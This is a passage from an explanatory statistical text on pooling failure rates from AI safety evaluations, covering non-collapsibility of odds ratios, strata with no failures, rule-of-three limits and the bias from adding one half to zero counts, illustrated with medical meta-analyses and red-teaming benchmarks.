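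Totals can hide differences between strata even when trial counts are equal. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to show less gender bias, and tested them before and after on multiple-choice questions about other social groups. All three models became more accurate overall on questions about physical appearance, but less accurate on the half of those questions that did not contain enough information for a definite answer. The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, but it does not meet the strict definition, because accuracy fell in one half and rose in the other, and the overall result is the average of the two. To find such a decline, an evaluator has to look at each stratum separately, because no pooled figure will show it.

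### Why the odds ratio can still differ

The identity does not hold for the odds ratio. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) gives an invented medical example with 10,000 exposed and 10,000 unexposed people of each sex. The disease affects 40% of exposed men and 20% of unexposed men, and 20% of exposed women and 10% of unexposed women. The risk ratio is 2.00 for men, for women, in the totals and after Mantel-Haenszel pooling. The odds ratio is 2.67 for men and 2.25 for women, but 2.43 in the totals and 2.50 after pooling, even though the exposed and unexposed groups have the same proportion of men and women.

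The reason is that odds divide cases by non-cases rather than by people. As Pearce explains, each new case removes one non-case, while the number of people in the study stays fixed. The balanced design equalizes the numbers of people but not the numbers of non-cases, which depend on the results.

The effect is easier to see when the odds ratio is the same in every category. Suppose each system has 100 trials in each of two categories. A fails in 50% of trials in the first category and 80% in the second, while B fails in 20% and 50%. The odds ratio is exactly 4 in both categories, but it is 3.45 when computed from the totals, so the odds ratio from the totals is not a weighted average of the category odds ratios.

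Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, call a measure *collapsible* if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups, with positive weights that sum to 1. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) proves that the risk difference is collapsible, with the subgroups' shares of the population as weights. The risk ratio is also collapsible, with different weights, but the odds ratio is not. *Making apples from oranges* notes that the discrepancy between the odds ratio for the whole population and those for the subgroups persists in an ideal randomized trial of any size.

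Non-collapsibility cannot create a gap between two systems that are equally safe in every category. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,372 combinations of sample size and effect strength in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, and the discrepancy disappeared whenever the exposure had no effect on the outcome. Researchers commonly compare the crude and adjusted odds ratios and attribute a difference of more than 10% to unequal groups. When the exposure has an effect, non-collapsibility also contributes to that difference, so the check can overstate or understate the influence of the unequal groups. It could mislead in a jailbreak test where half of the attacks succeed, and the risk ratio would be a better choice there.

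The problem practically disappears when failures are rare, because almost every trial is a non-failure. If B's failure rates in the two-category example were 0.2% and 0.5%, and the odds ratio were still 4 in each category, the odds ratio from the totals would be 3.99. In the balanced version of the eight-stratum data set, the pooled odds ratio is 0.602 and the crude one is 0.606. So if the crude and pooled odds ratios differ noticeably on a test with few failures, unequal trial counts are almost certainly the cause.

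### How trial counts become unequal

Adaptive red teaming is probably the most obvious reason that two systems in an AI evaluation have different mixes of trials across categories. Human or automated attackers follow up whatever works, so they make more attempts in the categories where a system has already begun to fail. If the two systems have different weak points, each ends up with most of its trials in the categories where it does worst.

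Researchers sometimes choose unequal numbers on purpose. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), people and AI raters checked the labels that an automated judge had given to models' responses. One sample contained 97 responses from 12 strata, 3 to 20 from each, so that there would be enough responses from rare categories to examine. A raw average would have given the rare categories too much weight, so the researchers reweighted the results when they corrected the judge's error rates. Anyone who later added up the rated responses without those weights would get the wrong rate.

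Dropping invalid answers can unbalance a test that began with identical prompts. Paraschou and colleagues asked models to reply with a single letter, which one of them, Mistral 7B, often did not do. After training, its rate of valid answers rose by 10.56% on questions about age but by only 4.95% on questions about disability. Paraschou and colleagues kept every question in the denominator. If they had dropped the invalid answers, the number of trials would have differed before and after training, by amounts that varied between categories. Stratifying by category would correct for this only if the dropped answers would have failed about as often as the remaining answers in the same category.

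Changes to a test suite have a similar effect. If the developers add 200 prompts on cyberattacks and nobody retests the older system, its total failure rate comes from a milder mix of prompts than the newer system's.

Early stopping is harder to correct for, because the number of trials then depends on the results. Suppose an evaluator tests each category until the first failure, then moves on. If the true failure rate is 5%, the observed rate (one failure divided by the number of trials) will average about 16%, because a failure that occurs early by chance produces a very high rate. Comparing the systems within strata removes the effect of the unequal mix but not this bias.

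To find how much unequal counts could matter, we can divide A's trials by B's in each stratum, then divide the largest of these ratios by the smallest. The mix cannot raise or lower the crude risk ratio by more than this factor. In the eight-stratum example, the ratios run from 1/3 in stratum 3 to 6 in stratum 1, so the limit is 18, and the actual effect was a factor of 3.63. If one system loses 5% of its answers in one category and 10% in another, while the other loses none, the limit is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Few comparisons with mostly zero counts are precise enough for a 6% error to matter.

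### Equal counts and the choice of mix

Giving both systems the same prompts makes the comparison fair for that set of prompts, but a different set could give a different answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured how much the mix of questions affects ordinary benchmark scores. It introduces BenchHub, which combines 54 benchmarks and labels every question by subject, skill and cultural setting. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on 32,954 questions in English and 21,541 in Korean. They then simulated 100 test sets of 1,000 questions under each of four sampling schemes: random sampling, sampling stratified by subject, and two that copied the subject mixes of MixEval, a broad benchmark, and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers.

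Every model faced the same questions, so unequal trial counts did not affect the results. Even so, a model's average accuracy varied across the four schemes by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and by as much as 7.25 points for one model in Korean. When a model was compared under two schemes, its ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean. With 100 simulated test sets per scheme, even a small shift in rank can be statistically significant, so these percentages show that shifts are common, but not that they are large.

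The differences between subjects were larger. In English, 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. A test set designed for a legal chatbot also had a different winner from a general one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that none of the eight Claude models in its data ranked in the overall top 20 on a leaderboard based on users' preferences, but three were in the top five in one category.

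These studies measured accuracy and preference. Safety failures are rarer and more concentrated, so the overall failure rate probably depends even more on the mix of prompts, at least in relative terms. In the balanced data set, doubling the trials in stratum 1 for both systems raises A's rate from 0.56% to 0.84% and B's from 0.92% to 1.32%. The risk ratio only changes from 0.61 to 0.63, because A's advantage in stratum 1 is similar to its advantage elsewhere. A risk ratio may carry over to another mix much better than the failure rates do, if it varies little between categories.

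### What stratifying cannot repair

Stratifying by category assumes that a trial means the same thing for both systems within each category. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily this assumption fails in jailbreak tests. They discuss a study that compared two attack methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method counted as successful on a prompt if any of 392 responses was a success, while the second had only one response per prompt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

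Chouldechova and colleagues also tried each of 160 prompts 50 times, without a jailbreak, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a very high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same prompts and model with one attempt each, although it used a different judge. If one system had 50 attempts per prompt and another had one, the resulting gap in failure rates would appear in every category, and pooling the categories would preserve it.

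A category can also contain prompts that do not test what its name suggests. The same 160 prompts cover 16 kinds of policy violation, with ten prompts each. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts on political activities. They judged seven others borderline and two clearly harmless. In some categories, such as adult content, models complied with 80–94% of the plain prompts. The Mantel-Haenszel method makes this problem worse, because its weights for the risk ratio grow with B's failure rate. A category full of harmless requests that both systems sensibly fulfill could influence the pooled ratio more than any other category.

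The pooled result can also mislead when the two systems receive different prompts in the same category. Suppose two equally safe systems each fail on 1% of the easy prompts and 10% of the hard ones. If 80% of A's prompts are hard but 20% of B's are, A will fail in 8.2% of its trials and B in 2.8%. The Mantel-Haenszel method cannot correct for this unequal mix because it occurs within one stratum. Adaptive red teaming makes this likely, because attackers write new prompts to suit each system.

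Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division stops changing the result. For a safety evaluation, that might mean separating easy prompts from hard ones, or treating every prompt as its own stratum. But the method gives no weight to a stratum with data from only one system, so if every prompt were its own stratum, prompts that only one system received would drop out. If the two systems had no prompts in common, the method could not compare them.

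## What does a stratum with no failures contribute?

Half of the 3,400 trials in the invented data set belong to strata in which neither system failed. These trials have no effect on the pooled risk ratio or odds ratio, but including them more than halves the pooled risk difference. Medical statisticians have long disagreed about whether such results should affect a ratio, and all the evidence below on that dispute comes from medicine.

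### Zeros in the two sums

In a single-zero stratum, only the system that failed adds to its sum. Without stratum 3, where B had the only failure, the risk ratio would be 0.61 instead of 0.57. If A had failed there instead of B, that failure would have added 300/400 = 0.75 to A's sum, because A ran only a quarter of the stratum's trials. The ratio would then have been 0.80.

A double-zero stratum adds nothing to either sum or to the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, whether it has 340 trials or 340,000.

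The Mantel-Haenszel method can produce a ratio even if no stratum has failures for both systems. *The identity of two meta-analytic likelihoods and the ignorability of double-zero studies* (Böhning and Sangnawakij, 2020) gives an example with 19 medical studies of deaths around birth. Nobody died in 11 of the studies, and in each of the other eight only one group had any deaths. Over all 19, one group had 1 death and the other had 9. No single study gives a usable ratio, but the Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio is 0.11, with a 95% interval of 0.014 to 0.88.

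### The risk difference with and without the empty strata

A double-zero stratum adds 0 to the numerator of the pooled risk difference but adds its full weight, *nm*/*N*, to the denominator. Strata 4 to 8 each have a weight of 100 × 240/340 = 70.6, so together they account for 352.9 of the total weight of 647.0. The risk difference is −1.774 ÷ 647.0, or −0.27 percentage points. Without these five strata, it is −1.774 ÷ 294.1, or −0.60 points.

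| Result | All eight strata | Without strata 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled risk ratio | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Pooled odds ratio | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Test statistic | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Pooled risk difference (points) | −0.27 | −0.60 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.83 to 0.28 | −1.82 to 0.61 |
| Crude risk ratio | 2.32 | 1.44 |

Both differences are correct, but the first is the average gap over all eight categories and the second is the average over the three with failures. The risk difference is therefore easy to change through the choice of categories. Adding five more categories like strata 4 to 8 would shrink it to −0.18 points without any change in either system.

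The opposite can happen when evaluators drop saturated tests. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, describe a similar problem in medicine, where reports of clinical trials often don't mention side effects that nobody had, which distorts pooled risk differences but not ratios. The change can also be small. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ZIBGLMM*, examined 19 trials of the drug misoprostol, five of which had no events. Including those five lowered the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference only from 0.6 to 0.5 points.

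With the Greenland-Robins variance, the empty strata don't change the statistical significance of the difference, because they shrink the estimate and its standard error by the same factor. In the example, the p-value is 0.33 with or without them. A re-analysis of trials of a diabetes drug, *Rosiglitazone*, pooled the risk differences from 54 trials, 16 of which recorded no heart attacks, and found no significant increase (p = 0.06). With this variance formula, the 16 trials could not have affected that p-value.

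The narrower interval in the table is partly false precision, because the formula assumes that every cell without failures has a true failure rate of zero. Suppose A really fails in 0.5% of trials in strata 4 to 8 and B never fails there. A would still have no failures in its 500 trials about 8% of the time, but the true difference would be 0.27 points higher, enough to cancel A's whole estimated advantage.

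### The conditional argument

The main argument for leaving double-zero strata out of a ratio starts by taking the total number of failures in a stratum as given. If failures are rare and A's failure rate is *R* times B's, each failure belongs to A with probability

*nR* ÷ (*nR* + *m*).

B's own failure rate, the *base rate*, has canceled out, so only the split of the failures between the systems carries information about *R*. In stratum 3, the probability that the single failure belongs to B is 300 ÷ (300 + 100*R*). This is 1 if *R* is 0, 0.75 if *R* is 1, and 0.6 if *R* is 2, so the stratum is weak evidence for a low ratio. A double-zero stratum has no failures to split, so the probability of the observed result is 1 for every value of *R*, and the stratum favors none of them. The same argument works for the odds ratio, where conditioning on the total gives the non-central hypergeometric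 distribution (the term used in the metafor documentation).

One could object that conditioning on the total throws information away. Böhning and Sangnawakij therefore compared this approach with a Poisson regression that doesn't condition on anything and gives each study its own base rate. For each value of *R*, the regression finds the base rate that fits best. In a study with no events, the best-fitting base rate is zero, and then zero events are certain whatever *R* is. Apart from a constant, both approaches give a stratum the log-likelihood

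*a* log *R* − (*a* + *b*) log(*m* + *nR*),

which is 0 for every *R* if *a* and *b* are both 0. On the 19 studies of deaths around birth, the two approaches gave identical estimates and intervals.

Böhning and Sangnawakij also show how the Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio fits in. The value of *R* with the highest likelihood satisfies

*R* = Σ[*am*/(*m* + *nR*)] ÷ Σ[*bn*/(*m* + *nR*)].

Setting *R* = 1 on the right-hand side gives the Mantel-Haenszel estimate. Substituting each result back in until the value converges gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is 0.59 in the worked example. Double-zero strata contribute nothing at any step.

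The conditional argument is also useful when one system has no failures anywhere and the usual interval doesn't exist. Suppose A had no failures and B still had its eight, so that the pooled risk ratio was 0. An evaluator could find the value of *R* at which all eight failures would belong to B only 5% of the time. That value is about 0.22, so the data would be hard to reconcile with A failing at more than 22% of B's rate.

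### The case for keeping them in the ratio

Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2007) argue in *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* that reviewers should pool the same trials whichever measure they use. They reason that risk differences already include trials without events, so ratios should too. They add that these trials show that event rates in both groups are low and relatively equal, and that leaving them out could exaggerate a treatment's effect.

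Friedrich and colleagues re-analyzed three published reviews with and without the trials that had no events in either group. Including these empty trials moved the ratios slightly toward 1, even where most of the trials were empty. The ratios moved because the re-analysis used inverse-variance pooling and added 0.5 to every count in a trial with a zero, which gives an empty trial with equally sized groups a ratio of exactly 1. The risk differences changed more, and in the most extreme review (8 events in one group and none in the other) the difference was no longer statistically significant.

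It's also hard to accept that the rates are "relatively equal". Finding no failures in either group suggests that both rates are low, but rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 would usually produce the same zeros. Deeks and colleagues make this point in the handbook, which describes leaving such studies out of ratio calculations as standard practice.

A better argument for including these strata is that their base rates may not be completely unknown. Suppose an evaluator knew from other data that B fails in 1% of trials in stratum 4. A's 0 failures in 100 trials would then be informative, because this result has a probability of 37% if A also fails 1% of the time, but only 13% if A fails 2% of the time. Nobody knows the base rate exactly, but an evaluator can estimate it from the other strata by assuming that all the base rates come from one distribution.

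Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Something Out of Nothing?*, used a model of this kind on 60 trials comparing two types of heart surgery. In 35 of the trials, no patient in either group had a stroke. The odds ratio was 0.705 with or without those 35 trials. They then doubled the number of control patients in those trials and changed nothing else. The estimate that included them rose to 0.756, and its interval now just included 1. Multiplying the control groups by five instead raised it to 0.787. In this model, then, trials with no strokes can affect the odds ratio through the relative sizes of their groups.

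Fan and colleagues also simulated data. When the groups were equal in size, dropping the empty trials made almost no difference. But when most trials had twice as many control patients as treated ones, dropping the empty trials raised the rate of false alarms from 4.8% to 10.1% in data sets where the treatments were equally safe. The dropped trials usually had two control patients for every treated one, so removing them made the control group look riskier than it was.

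This bias can't affect the Mantel-Haenszel ratio, which is the same with and without empty strata. The simulations also suited the shared-rate model unusually well. In the version with the lowest event rates, the base rates averaged 0.26% and 99% of them were below 0.43%. Harm categories in AI evaluations differ far more. Opus 5's failure rate, for example, was 0% on child safety and 3.11% on disordered eating. Using one category to estimate the other's base rate seems hard to justify.

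A model that shares base rates falls between the Mantel-Haenszel method and the crude comparison, which treats all strata as having the same base rate. The more similar the model assumes the strata are, the more the strata with no failures affect the estimate. When harm categories have very different base rates, it is probably better to leave those with no failures out of the ratio by default.

Li and colleagues try to relax the assumption. Their model distinguishes *structural* zeros, which come from populations with practically no risk, from *chance* zeros, where an event could have happened but didn't. At an event rate of 1%, a study of 1,000 people would have no events only about 4 times in 100,000, so a zero in a large study is probably structural. In the misoprostol trials, this model gave a risk ratio of 2.98, and a model without structural zeros gave 2.81. Li and colleagues conclude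 that ignoring trials with no events can make a real difference, but the Mantel-Haenszel ratio, which ignores them, was 2.84.

They also re-analyzed 1,111 Cochrane data sets. Their model with the empty trials and a conventional analysis without them disagreed about the direction of the effect in 13% of cases. The two analyses differ in both model and data, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the empty trials. Two models that both included the empty trials still disagreed in 3.8% of cases.

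The choice of model can matter much more than whether empty trials are included. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the 60 surgery trials that used a *beta-binomial* model, another way of sharing base rates. It gave a risk ratio of 0.51 with the 35 empty trials and 0.53 without them, while the Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio for the same data is 0.70.

The standard beta-binomial model also pools the control groups across studies before comparing them with the treated groups, which discards the information about which two groups belonged to the same study. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (Mathes, Schulz and Kuss, 2026) proposes a version that keeps each study's two groups together. The two versions usually gave similar results in simulations, but they could differ sharply when study sizes and the number of studies with no events varied a lot. The same concern would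 apply to an evaluation with 100 trials in some categories and thousands in others.

### Exact methods and published practice

*Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that includes studies with no events and doesn't need a large sample. For each candidate odds ratio, the method simulates data and checks how far the simulated Mantel-Haenszel estimates fall from the candidate. It keeps the candidate if, for at least one set of base rates, the estimate from the real data isn't unusually far away.

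Chen and colleagues applied this to 48 trials of rosiglitazone, 25 of which had no cardiovascular deaths. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of cardiovascular death was 0.96 to 3.28 with all 48 trials and 0.85 to 3.80 without those 25. They take the narrower interval as evidence that the 25 trials contain information about the odds ratio.

This conclusion is doubtful, because by the method's definition the empty trials should never narrow the interval. One allowed set of base rates makes the rate practically zero in every empty trial, which has the same effect as dropping those trials. Including them only adds sets of base rates to choose from, so the method should keep at least as many candidates. The narrower interval probably comes from the numerical search over 48 unknown base rates, which may have missed the best set. Fan and colleagues report that two earlier papers on exact methods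 found wider intervals whenever the analysis included empty studies.

Most medical reviewers leave out double-zero studies without discussing how this might affect their results. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses*, surveyed 640 reviews of side effects. Of the 223 that had double-zero studies, 170 (76%) excluded them, and 148 of those did not discuss what effect this might have had. Of the 50 that included them, 31 added a small number to the counts and four added up the totals. Nearly all reviews kept their single-zero studies.

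Xu and colleagues conclude that whether an empty study is informative depends on the method and its assumptions, and they recommend trying several methods. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is the same with or without the empty strata, so an evaluator who uses it would need a different kind of model to test whether they matter. Reporting how many strata were empty, and how many trials each system ran in them, takes little effort and lets readers judge for themselves.

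### Limits on each system's own failure rate

A double-zero stratum is poor evidence about which system is safer, but it does put an upper limit on each system's plausible failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

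*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three to AI safety tests. If a system has no failures in 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. With no failures in 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. In each of strata 4 to 8, A had no failures in 100 trials, so its limit is 2.95%, or 3% by the rule. B had none in 240, so its limit is 1.24%. An observed risk difference of 0 in such a stratum is therefore compatible with A's failure rate being almost 3 percentage points higher than B's, or B's being more than 1 point higher than A's.

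B's limit is lower because the evaluator chose to run more trials on B, so it doesn't show that B is safer. Deeks and colleagues warn against this inference in medicine. Across the five strata combined, A has 0 failures in 500 trials and a limit of 0.6%, but this limit applies only to the average failure rate of the five categories. A rate of 3% in one category and 0% in the other four would also average 0.6%.

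Comparing two systems takes far more data than showing that one system's failure rate is below a given limit. According to Kaur, a system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. An evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. The strata in the worked example are too small for either purpose, since a system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure.

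A result with no failures is also weaker evidence when failures are rarer. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. This is a problem for catastrophic harms, where even a very low failure rate could be unacceptable. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the 5% level would take almost 30,000 prompts without a failure.

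These limits apply only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Real attacks might resemble the benchmarks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them to compare. Without some assumption linking the test to actual use, finding no failures in the test sets no limit on the failure rate in use.

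The trials must also be independent, which can greatly reduce their number in adaptive red teaming. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. If that trial produces no failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate for such attacks is 95%.

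## What happens when one half is added to tables with a zero?

The Mantel-Haenszel pooled odds ratio for the invented data set is 0.567, and calculating it requires no adjustment for zeros. Many programs nevertheless add 0.5 to all four counts of a 2×2 table that contains a zero, an adjustment called a *continuity correction*. Correcting stratum 3, the only single-zero stratum, raises the ratio to 0.638. Correcting the five double-zero strata as well raises it to 0.899. With twenty double-zero strata instead of five, the ratio would be 1.36, and the added counts would make system A look less safe than B.

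The practice comes from medicine, and so do most of the published cases below. The exception is a 2026 comparison of coding agents.

### Why software adds one half

Inverse-variance pooling of log ratios needs a log ratio and its variance from each stratum, and neither is defined when one system had no failures. Adding 0.5 to every count makes both finite. The risk difference is always defined, but when neither system had failures its estimated variance is 0, which would give the stratum infinite weight without the correction. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2021) traces the correction to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane.

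There is a mathematical reason to choose 0.5 over other small numbers. Suppose an analyst adds *c* to a system's failures and *c* to its non-failures before calculating the log odds. If the true failure rate is *p* and there are *n* trials, the average error of the result is approximately

(*c* − ½)(1 − 2*p*) ÷ (*np*(1 − *p*)),

which is zero when *c* is ½. But this approximation only works if the expected number of failures, *np*, is fairly large. With five expected failures, adding 0.5 leaves an average error of less than 1%. With half a failure expected, the average log odds corresponds to a failure rate about 60% too high. If a system fails once in 2,000 trials and an evaluator runs 100, the corrected figure is more than ten times too high on average. So one half is a good choice for moderate counts and a poor one for the sparse tables where software actually uses it.

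Deeks and colleagues explain in the Cochrane handbook that the Mantel-Haenszel ratios need a correction only if the same count is zero in every stratum. In a safety evaluation, that normally means that one system never failed. The handbook adds that many programs nevertheless apply the same rule to both methods. The manual page for *meta summarize*, a command in the statistics package Stata, suggests a reason. It defines the pooled ratio as a weighted average of the separate ratios, so a program that follows this formula literally needs a ratio from every table. Multiplying each ratio by its weight would cancel the division by zero, but only if the program simplifies the formula before computing the ratios.

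The correction is crude even when one system has no failures in any stratum. Suppose A had no failures and B still had its eight. Adding 0.5 to the counts in strata 1 to 3 gives a pooled odds ratio of 0.16, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.87. This is a much weaker conclusion than the conditional method draws from the same data. That method uses the probability that all eight failures would belong to B, and gives an upper limit of about 0.29 at the same confidence level.

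### A different half in the test

Software manuals also use the name "continuity correction" for the half unit subtracted inside the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which changes the p-value but not the counts or the pooled ratio. metafor's *Meta-Analysis via the Mantel-Haenszel Method* describes one setting, "correct", for the half unit in the test, which is on by default, and another, "add", for the 0.5 in the counts. StatsDirect's *Mantel-Haenszel Test and Odds Ratio Meta-analysis* states that the program calculates the test from the original counts, even when it adds 0.5 to them for the odds ratio. The p-value and the odds ratio can therefore come from slightly different data. An evaluator who reports a result "with continuity correction" should specify which correction was used.

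### What the correction does to the data set

Stratum 3 had 0 failures in 100 trials of A and 1 in 300 trials of B. Adding one half to each cell gives A 0.5 failures and 100.5 non-failures, and B 1.5 failures and 299.5 non-failures. The stratum's contribution to the numerator of the pooled odds ratio rises from 0 to 0.5 × 299.5/402 = 0.373, and its contribution to the denominator rises from 0.250 to 1.5 × 100.5/402 = 0.375. The new totals are 2.695 and 4.222, so the pooled odds ratio is 0.638.

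Without stratum 3, the ratio is 0.604. Adding the stratum, whose only failure is B's, lowers the ratio to 0.567 without the correction and raises it to 0.638 with it. Inverse-variance pooling has the same problem, as its risk ratio rises from 0.62 for strata 1 and 2 to 0.65 after adding the corrected stratum 3.

There are two separate effects here. When failures are rare and only B failed, the corrected odds ratio in a stratum is approximately

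(*m*/*n*) ÷ (2*b* + 1).

If both systems had the same number of trials, *m*/*n* would be 1, and one failure by B against none by A would give a corrected ratio of about 1/3, which is closer to 1 than the uncorrected ratio of 0. But *m*/*n* is 3 in stratum 3, which cancels the 3 in the denominator and leaves a ratio of 0.99. If B had run 400 trials instead of 300, the ratio would have been 1.33, and a stratum in which only B failed would have counted as evidence against A.

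In a double-zero stratum, *b* is 0 and the formula reduces to *m*/*n*. Strata 4 to 8 each have 100 trials of A and 240 of B, so each gets a ratio of about 2.4. This ratio comes entirely from the evaluator's choice of trial counts, because half a failure in about 100 trials is a higher rate than half a failure in about 240.

The table shows the pooled odds ratio under different corrections. The second-to-last column uses a correction that depends on the number of trials. The last column uses the balanced version of the data set, in which both systems have the same number of trials in each stratum.

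| Strata corrected | 0.5 added | Proportional correction | 0.5 added, balanced trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.602 |
| Stratum 3 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.611 |
| Stratum 3 and five double-zero strata | 0.899 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Stratum 3 and twenty double-zero strata | 1.359 | 0.789 | 0.728 |

The ratio moves toward 1 but cannot cross it when trials are balanced, whereas eight double-zero strata are enough to push it past 1 when trials are unequal. The risk ratio changes in almost the same way, from 0.573 to 0.644, 0.900 and 1.35.

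Adding one half to the cells of double-zero strata also makes the result look more precise, because the variance formula treats the added halves as real failures. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.19 to 1.67 without correction and 0.36 to 2.22 with six corrected strata. The second interval is narrower on the logarithmic scale. With 45 double-zero strata, the corrected ratio would be 1.71 and its interval 1.02 to 2.86. An evaluator would then report that A is significantly less safe, although A's failure rate is no higher than B's in any stratum.

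Most dedicated programs leave double-zero strata out of ratios, so the worst results occur only when an analyst includes them, on purpose or by accident. Some analysts do, as in most of the medical reviews in Xu and colleagues' survey that kept such studies. Correcting single-zero studies is even more common. Xu and colleagues found that 72 of the 84 reviews from 2008 to 2011 with such studies used a continuity correction. Accidental inclusion of double-zero strata seems quite likely in AI evaluation, where people often write their own analysis scripts and a natural line of code is "if any count is zero, add 0.5 to the table".

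### Corrections that depend on the number of trials

Sweeting and colleagues proposed a correction in 2004 that removes the bias from unequal trial counts. It adds *n*/*N* to system A's failures and non-failures, and *m*/*N* to system B's. The two amounts always sum to 1, and both are 0.5 when the systems have equal numbers of trials. (The literature often describes each amount as proportional to the reciprocal of the other group's size, which comes to the same thing.)

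This correction adds 0.294 to A's counts and 0.706 to B's in strata 4 to 8. Both systems then have the same corrected failure rate, so each stratum's odds ratio is exactly 1. In stratum 3, the correction adds 0.25 to A's counts and 0.75 to B's, giving an odds ratio of 0.43, which correctly points toward B being less safe. With twenty double-zero strata, the pooled odds ratio is 0.79 instead of 1.36.

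This correction still pulls the estimate toward 1, because it makes every double-zero stratum count as evidence that the systems are equally safe. Friedrich and colleagues tried it on their most extreme medical example, in which only one group had any events. Including the trials without events changed the result from statistically significant to non-significant for the risk ratio, the odds ratio and the risk difference. When they added 0.5 instead, this happened only for the risk difference.

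Changing the constant does little to change the direction of the bias if the same amount is added to both systems. Wei and colleagues describe a version of the correction that adds 1 to every count, and propose a hybrid that adds 0.5 to each system's failures, 1 to A's number of trials and 0.5 to B's. In strata 4 to 8, the risk ratio is 2.39 with the standard correction, 2.37 when 1 is added to every count and 2.38 with the hybrid. A smaller constant would give these strata less weight in the Mantel-Haenszel sums, but the choice would be hard to justify.

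Sweeting and colleagues also suggested a correction that pulls the sparse studies toward an initial estimate of the ratio, instead of toward 1. The initial estimate comes from studies in which both groups had events. The correction can't be used on Friedrich and colleagues' extreme example, because no trial in it had events in both groups. In the invented data set, the initial estimate would come from strata 1 and 2 alone, so the correction would mostly repeat the result from those two strata.

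Efthimiou reports that the proportional correction performs better than 0.5 in inverse-variance pooling, but notes the criticism that any such choice is arbitrary and can affect the result. For the Mantel-Haenszel ratio, an evaluator can usually avoid the choice by making no correction. In newer simulations by Zabriskie and colleagues, however, a few alternative corrections did better with Mantel-Haenszel pooling than no correction. That is a reason to study those alternatives, but it doesn't justify adding the standard 0.5.

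### Three cases from medicine

The effect can be small when there are plenty of events. metafor's *Comparison of the Mantel-Haenszel Method in Different Software* analyzes 18 trials of catheters treated to prevent bloodstream infections. Five had infections only in the group with standard catheters, and one had none in either group. Without a correction, the pooled odds ratio is 0.299, with a 95% interval of 0.193 to 0.462. Stata, Cochrane's Review Manager (RevMan) and Comprehensive Meta-Analysis all gave 0.317, with an interval of 0.208 to 0.483. When metafor's maintainer added 0.5 to the five single-zero trials and dropped the double-zero trial, metafor gave the same result as the other three programs.

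The two results differ by only 6%, too little to change a doctor's decision. The trials recorded 114 infections in total, the groups were mostly similar in size, and the correction added just 2.5 infections to each group. The invented data set has 21 failures, so each added half has a larger effect on the result.

The difference is often larger. In *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials*, Tsujimoto, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to re-analyze 885 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. In about 30% of them, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio with the 0.5 correction differed from the uncorrected one by a factor of roughly 1.25 or more in either direction. The corrected ratio differed this much from the logistic regression estimate in a similar share.

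Tsujimoto and colleagues applied each method to all 885 data sets, whichever method the original analysis had used, so 30% isn't necessarily the share of published results that were wrong by that much. According to Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, 64% of the original analyses had used the Mantel-Haenszel method in RevMan, which adds 0.5 automatically. Some of the other analyses probably used methods with their own problems.

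Ades and colleagues wrote to the journal because they thought "bias" was too mild a word for a procedure that statisticians had always known to be incorrect. Their example was a 2014 Cochrane review of antibiotics given during labor to prevent group B streptococcus infection in newborns. The review reported a ratio of 0.17 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.74). They calculate that the correction made the treatment look less effective by a factor of almost 2, so the uncorrected ratio would be roughly 0.09.

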